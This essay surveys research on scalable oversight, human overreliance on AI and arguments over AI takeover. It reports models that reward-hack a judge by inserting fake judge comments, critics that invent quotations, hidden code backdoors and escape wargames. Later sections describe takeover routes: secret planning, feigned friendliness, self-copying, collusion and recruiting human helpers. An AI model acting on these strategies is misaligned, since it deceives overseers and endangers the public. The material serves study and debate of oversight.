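In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five versions of an experiment about unfamiliar science and technology. About half began with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. In the main version, people chose between a true and a false claim, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. People who questioned a single AI adviser instead went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

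The improvement from debate is less impressive because the judges started below 50 per cent. They would have gained almost nine points by guessing at random the second time. After the debate, more than four in ten still chose the false claim. Combining several judges' votes worked better, raising the groups' accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when confident votes counted for more. Letting judges discuss the debate before deciding added nothing.

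Debate had mixed results with weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. This matters because people couldn't read every debate about a superintelligence's work and would have to leave many to AI judges.

AI judges did better in panels of different models than in panels of copies of one model, which also seem to forecast poorly as a group. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, they abandoned a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time.

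Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. The strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, the critic said whether it agreed and why, and the weaker model judged the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a ministry might get most of the benefit of a debate from one good independent critique.

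Collaboration between AI advisers may work better than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that a procedure in which two AI advisers worked together to resolve their disagreements beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons.

### When the system learns to fool its judge

The debaters in these experiments didn't learn from the verdicts. A system trained on verdicts gets better at whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using as judge a weaker model that never saw the correct answers.

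Without a critic, the model learned to add comments written as if they came from the judge or another participant. By 60 per cent of the way through training, it did this almost every time. The judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, with a reward for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong.

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
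|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the first and last rows. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its best level as training continued. If accuracy fell with further training, someone who couldn't measure it, as with a long-term plan, wouldn't know when to stop.

But the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited them to 50 to 150 words. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. A round of rebuttal compensated for much of the judge's weakness, although extra rounds hadn't helped in Elasky and colleagues' tests. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches the players to fool the judge unless somebody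 restricts them.

### As the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as a system pulls ahead of its overseer. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. Fourteen AI models played games in which one side tried to defeat the other's oversight, and most models got one rating for each role. The overseer's chance of winning is

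1 / (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. In debate, models with higher general ratings were better judges but didn't win more often as debaters. When the task was to hide a fault in a computer program, stronger models won more often, while stronger overseers did only slightly better than weaker ones. The stronger models won more often because they were more likely to make faults that worked, not because they disguised them better.

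An overseer could also use a chain of systems, in which each one checks a slightly stronger one. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over a system with the same general rating, and that ratings in the game rise point for point with general ratings. Against a system 800 points above it, the overseer is 400 points behind in the game and has a 9 per cent chance of success. If it instead checks a system 200 points above it, which checks the next, and so on, each of the four checks has a 76 per cent chance of success, and all four succeed 33 per cent of the time. The chain does better than a single direct check but still usually fails, and one untrustworthy system that passes its check can make every later check unreliable.

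Engels and colleagues estimated how often the best chain would succeed against a system whose general rating was 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

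Debate has the highest figure only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, so 51.7 per cent is barely better than chance. All four figures are extrapolations, since the general ratings of the 14 models covered a range of only 274 points, so the direction of the trend is more believable than the numbers. The overseers were also AI models, which don't get bored or assume that a system is safe because it has been right repeatedly, as people can.

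### What people miss

Human reviewers can miss even obvious dangers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, a programming tool that asks for permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused, while an automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support making the automatic check the default. The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects.

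Hidden faults are harder to notice because nothing prompts people to look for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. When the fault made a test fail, people readily found it. When the code passed the tests, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. A bad epidemic plan may also show no obvious fault until the hospitals fill up.

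Expertise gives only partial protection against bad advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing an AI's suggestion. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82.3 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong.

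Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found a similar pattern among people answering reasoning questions. Consulting an AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). People became more confident even when about half the AI's answers were wrong. They accepted its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time (The Next Web, *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*).

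Deferring to an AI can still be sensible. If those two effects stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, consulting it would help on average whenever it was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. But people also follow bad advisers. In a later experiment with an AI that was usually wrong, people's accuracy fell from 27 per cent without it to 9 per cent with it. Paying them for correct answers raised their accuracy with the AI only to 16 per cent, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

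Asking the AI to explain itself doesn't necessarily help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a small test in which 27 people solved visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer made them more accurate, but then seeing its explanation only made them more confident. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced overreliance, but only when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. People also relied less on wrong advice if they made their own decision before seeing the AI's.

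Other studies suggest that these experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found people relying too much on AI and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks or special knowledge of them. The evidence of overreliance was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the degree of overreliance seems to depend partly on whether people are accountable for the decision. A minister's advisers might therefore check a plan more carefully than paid testers check a command, though the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar kind of work.

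### Time pressure and volume

Some of the regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that people check less when they are in a hurry, but the experimental evidence is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a related study, reports that when an AI repeated a pathologist's mistaken estimate of how much of a sample was tumour, this made the pathologist more likely to keep it, and that time pressure weakened this effect.

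There is clearer evidence that people oversee less carefully as the number of requests grows. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they seem to think harder about plans than about single commands. But some users may have rejected a plan only because they wanted something different, so the rejections don't show that people noticed mistakes.

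AI reviewers can take over some of the reading. Scientists compared human and AI reviews of published papers for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). One scientist noted that an AI reviewer had found an apparent error by reading the raw code, which a human reviewer would not have opened. AI reviewers accepted only about 1 per cent of faulty programs in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026).

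These code reviewers also wrongly rejected nearly 4 per cent of correct programs when asked only for a verdict. If one program in 1,000 had a fault, they would raise about 37 false alarms for each real one. Somebody would have to check every alarm, and might get used to dismissing them.

### From known answers to long plans

These experiments need questions that somebody can already answer, unlike the plans people would most need help judging. Kenton and colleagues warn that a weak judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one when there is no objective answer to check. They add that their judge and the model it oversaw had similar designs and training. The gap between a person and a superintelligence might cause different kinds of failure.

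Checking an AI's answer against a known one doesn't show whether its method was sound. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines AI systems that reach correct answers to science problems through shortcuts that avoid the reasoning the problems were meant to test. AI judges tended to miss these shortcuts when the problems were too hard for the judges themselves. The same could happen with a policy. If an epidemic ends early because the virus mutates, the ministry may wrongly credit the AI's plan and trust its next one.

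Wen and colleagues' agents made rapid progress because a computer could score every attempt. The researchers could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have. But the researchers expect agents trained only on results to produce ideas that are hard to verify. If the idea were a ten-year economic plan, people couldn't use a quick score to judge it instead. Recent AI models also often detect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in an experiment is a weaker guide to what they would do elsewhere.

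Testers who approved an obviously dangerous command are unlikely to find a subtle flaw in a national plan, but most of them were probably clicking through requests without reading them. A government could give a hundred experts a month to study one plan. That would help with inattention, but much less with the problem in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where people read both sides of the argument and often still couldn't tell which was right.

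## Would better planning be enough for an AI to take control?

An AI that could get a bad plan past a health minister might also be able to hide a plan to replace the government. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, said that a takeover would mean AI systems "call the shots". He said that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

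### The argument that it would

*Superintelligence 8* describes Bostrom's takeover scenario in four stages. First, researchers build an AI that helps improve itself. The AI then becomes the main source of its own improvement and gains any superpowers it lacked. Next, it makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes human control. Finally, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the start so they can't resist.

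Bostrom's scenario assumes that the AI is already far ahead when it starts planning. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with all six of the superpowers he lists could very probably take control, but this almost follows from the definition. The harder question is whether any AI could get that far ahead.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a better planner can win from a weaker position. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another supplement to their book, they point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could start a game without one of his rooks and still beat most people. They call a planner "instrumentally efficient" relative to you if you can't predict any of the ways it will fail to reach its goals. Such a planner will have noticed every flaw you can see in its plan, though it needn't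 be perfect.

They contrast this with Ultron, an AI in a 2015 film that tries to wipe out humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. Many viewers could think of a better plan, and so could ChatGPT when Yudkowsky and Soares asked it. They think people who expect to outwit a superintelligence are often imagining an opponent like Ultron.

The chess comparison doesn't show how large a disadvantage an AI could overcome outside chess. Carlsen couldn't win with only a king, and an AI might start with no money, no army and only the computers its owners let it use. But it might also have access to a company's systems and millions of customers, which would put it in a much stronger position.

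The AI also needs only one route that works, whereas its opponents have to block them all. If it could make 20 independent attempts with a 5 per cent chance of success each, it would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But people might shut it down after the first failure. If it can keep trying until it succeeds or somebody stops it, we can calculate its chance of success by taking the earlier formula for a planner that repeats failed steps and replacing the chance of noticing a failure with the chance of surviving one.

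| Chance of surviving each failure | Chance of eventual success at 5% per attempt |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

Having many routes to control therefore helps mainly if the AI can fail without anyone noticing. The AI might instead wait until a single attempt was likely to succeed, but its opponents could use that time to improve their defences or build a stronger AI of their own.

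### A contest against assisted humans

Barak and Edelman object that the AI's opponents would have AI too. They argue that people would lose control only if somebody builds a powerful AI with long-term goals and if, in several key fields, only AIs with long-term goals are powerful. If the second condition is false, people could use equally powerful AIs that only do short jobs, such as designing a bridge or finding faults in a program, and a rogue AI would have to beat people who had those tools.

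They doubt the second hypothesis partly because extra intelligence may bring smaller gains over long horizons. They also point out that three of Bostrom's superpowers, hacking, inventing technology and making money, correspond to the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers. AIs with short-term goals could do this work for the defenders. For example, these AIs could help people prove that far more software is secure, which would also protect against human hackers.

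Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term goals are unlikely to emerge from short-term training. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict the next word of human writing. If GPT-3 had aimed for the best total score over a long text, it could have repeated "blah" forever. The first few repetitions would have scored badly, but after about ten, the next "blah" would have been easy to predict. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

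This argument has become weaker since 2022. Companies now use much more reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for the result of a whole job instead of each word. The agents that translated Bun worked towards one goal for eleven days. But they stopped when they had finished, and a system can pursue a goal for days without having any goal that lasts for years.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people could keep up with AI, even with better tools. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they imagine someone who controls ten computers by thought, and an AI that controls a million and works ten thousand times faster. This is a good argument that people couldn't keep up if they did the thinking themselves. The humans Barak and Edelman describe could leave most of the thinking to their own AIs, but then they would have to trust those AIs.

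### Can people trust the AI on their side?

If the assistants are as capable as the rogue AI, they may be dangerous for the same reasons. They might even be copies of it. If a government asked such an assistant to look for signs of a takeover, the assistant might be helping to carry it out.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, compares defending against a superintelligence to guarding against spies. Ordinary computer security assumes that some things are certainly on your side, such as your spam filter. The CIA can't assume this about its own staff, because some of them might be Russian spies however good its computer security is. The group concludes that people facing a superintelligence would need to know that their own systems were loyal.

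The researcher Eric Drexler is more hopeful. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that people can divide work among many AI systems, as organisations divide it among departments. He also asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish superintelligent systems. One such condition might be that any system could expose the others.

Suppose a takeover needs ten AI systems to stay silent, and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting the plot. The chance that all ten stay silent is about 11 per cent if they decide independently, but 80 per cent if they are copies that always make the same choice. A government would therefore be safer with assistants from different companies. But these companies train their systems on much of the same writing, using similar methods, so the assistants might be less independent than they seem. People also have to tell true reports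 from false ones, which weaker judges often fail to do.

### Intelligence and power

In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say the debate concentrates too much on intelligence when power is what matters. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can change the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another tool that adds to human power.

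*Superintelligence 8* quotes a related objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution gave other animals no similar power. On this view, a superintelligence might be smarter than people without controlling them, just as elephants are smarter than mice but don't control them.

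Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. An AI's abilities must first give it power, and that power must then lead to a loss of control. Many safety researchers think people can't prevent the first step, so they try to give AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs like those that stop trading when a stock market crashes.

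They also expect people to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users will determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT to help make clinical decisions, often without their hospitals deciding that they should. In a survey of government employees, 51 per cent used AI at least several times a week. The AI Futures Project is most concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces, which could give an AI a lot of power without waiting for the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap in an argument about whether AI could seize power.

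The AI Futures Project also argues that intelligence is clear enough to compare, at least when the difference is large. People can argue about whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a human, but nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is. The project sees no reason for any skill to reach its limit at the human level. The best persuader in a village would probably be less persuasive than the best in a city of a million.

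Intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. A clever prisoner, for example, may still be unable to escape. But limits on an AI's access are only useful if people keep them in place even when removing them would let the AI earn more money or win a war.

### How much foresight does a takeover need?

Barak and Edelman assume that taking over the world would require very long-term plans, such as setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building secret laboratories. If that is right, people would be protected if greater intelligence improved long-term planning only slightly.

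But an AI might need much less foresight. Hacking, persuasion and weapons research all reward skill at short tasks with quick feedback. A hacker knows within seconds whether a password works. An AI that became far better than its opponents at such tasks could gain control of enough computers or weapons to win without predicting politics years ahead. So Barak and Edelman's argument that AI will excel at short tasks also helps explain how an AI could take over.

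Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that even AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they had enough resources. Planning would matter in such a conflict, but no more than in an ordinary war.

Defenders benefit from short-term skills too. If their AIs find and repair security holes before a rogue AI can use them, hacking may not be enough for it to take control. Attackers have an advantage where defence is slow, because an AI could exploit a fault in minutes while a hospital might take months to replace its old software.

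### How persuasive is AI?

Researchers have measured persuasion more thoroughly than any other route to power. Barak and Edelman were sceptical of superhuman persuasion in 2022, noting that greater intelligence is little help in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child.

Two large experiments followed in 2025, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). In one, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, it did better than human persuaders 64.4 per cent of the time. The other involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues.

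Newer models can also be more persuasive than political advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, some people watched an advertisement supporting lower college fees for illegal immigrants, and others discussed the subject with one of four AI models. The advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the models raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the models shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with about 5.9 for an advertisement in an earlier study.

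The comparison favours the AI, because the advertisement lasted no more than a minute, while the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words and could answer objections. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the effects may have faded. But an earlier study in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so newer models may be more persuasive.

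Professional persuaders are a harder test for AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Both tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence, 14.7 pence more than the canvassers did. Typing may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage if they usually relied on their voices or faces.

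Changing someone's opinion also differs from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI persuaded some of them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But its effects on attitudes had no detectable relationship to its effects on behaviour. Giving people information changed their attitudes but didn't seem to make them more likely to act. So an AI that is good at changing opinions may not be good at starting a political movement.

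Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. These experiments don't test that prediction, because people lose very little by signing a petition or giving away part of £1. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to a test in which people could give up a £20 bonus. Nobody has shown that an AI could persuade a guard to open a missile silo.

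However, an AI might not need to persuade any particular guard. It could pay people, or ask each of them to do something that seemed harmless. If one person in 100,000 would help with something dangerous, an AI that talked to 100 million people could find 1,000 helpers. It would also have to avoid alerting the rest, since even a few reports to the police might expose the plan.

### Giving control away

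People could also lose control without any AI planning to take it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* distinguishes a rapid takeover from one in which AI gradually accumulates power and resources. In the gradual version, each decision might require planning only a short way ahead, like the decisions of a firm that grows 1 per cent a month faster than its rival.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a version of this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and firms serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did most of this work, people could no longer gain much by threatening to stop doing it. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and the companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

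Decisions could pass to AI in a similar way. In an earlier example, the minister could refuse an opaque epidemic plan, but 400 more people would die. Suppose the ministry instead accepts such plans for 20 years, and its experts retire without training successors. The ministry's own best plan might then save 2,000 fewer lives than before. Refusing the AI's plan would now lead to 2,400 more deaths, six times as many as before, even though the AI hasn't improved or deceived anybody.

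The minister could still sign each plan, but that might give the minister very little control. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person has to approve every AI decision, the person usually becomes a "rubber stamp" or loses to a competitor that skips approval. They expect businesses to keep control anyway, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes. For example, the self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had a better safety record. But this pressure works best against AI that makes obvious mistakes, and people would be most tempted to stop checking an AI whose plans kept working.

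A government could slow this loss by paying a separate team to keep making its own plans, and by sometimes using those plans even when the AI's looked better. In the example, more people would die when the team's plans were used, so voters might object. A country at war would also find this harder, because an enemy that trusted its AI completely might act faster.

This slower route doesn't require the AI to be hostile, and the results might be good if it kept doing what people wanted. But if it stopped, people would have no practical way to change course.

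### Warnings in late 2026

Christiano told the Toronto audience that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a few days later, he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down.

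These figures imply a pessimistic view of what would follow the arrival of superintelligence. If only a superintelligence could take over, and the chance of superintelligence is at most one in three, then a 10 per cent risk of takeover means that a superintelligence would have at least a 30 per cent chance of taking control within the year.

Christiano's main reason is that AI companies are increasingly automating their own research, which could rapidly improve their systems. He adds that the companies' security is too weak, so if one delayed releasing a dangerous system, somebody might steal it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them, and said "I think they should stop that right now" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk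 next year at about 10%*). Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how Christiano thinks a takeover could happen. A group of AI agents inside a company gains control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet and overthrow the American government. This could all happen within six to twelve months. The scenario depends much more on hacking, copying and fast research than on planning decades ahead, so Barak and Edelman's doubts about long horizons provide little reassurance.

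Christiano's probabilities depend on several uncertain steps, especially how quickly automated research would lead to superintelligence, and nobody can check them against a record of past takeovers. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, put it above 50 per cent. Both thought that even the lower figure justified serious preparation.

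People also disagree about what a superintelligence would do. Yudkowsky, Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in *The Problem* (2025) that they expected human extinction if anyone built one with anything like current methods. A review in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book that they haven't settled whether an AI with bad goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. Those AIs still depend on people who can retrain them or switch them off, so their behaviour is limited evidence of how a superintelligence would treat people who couldn't.
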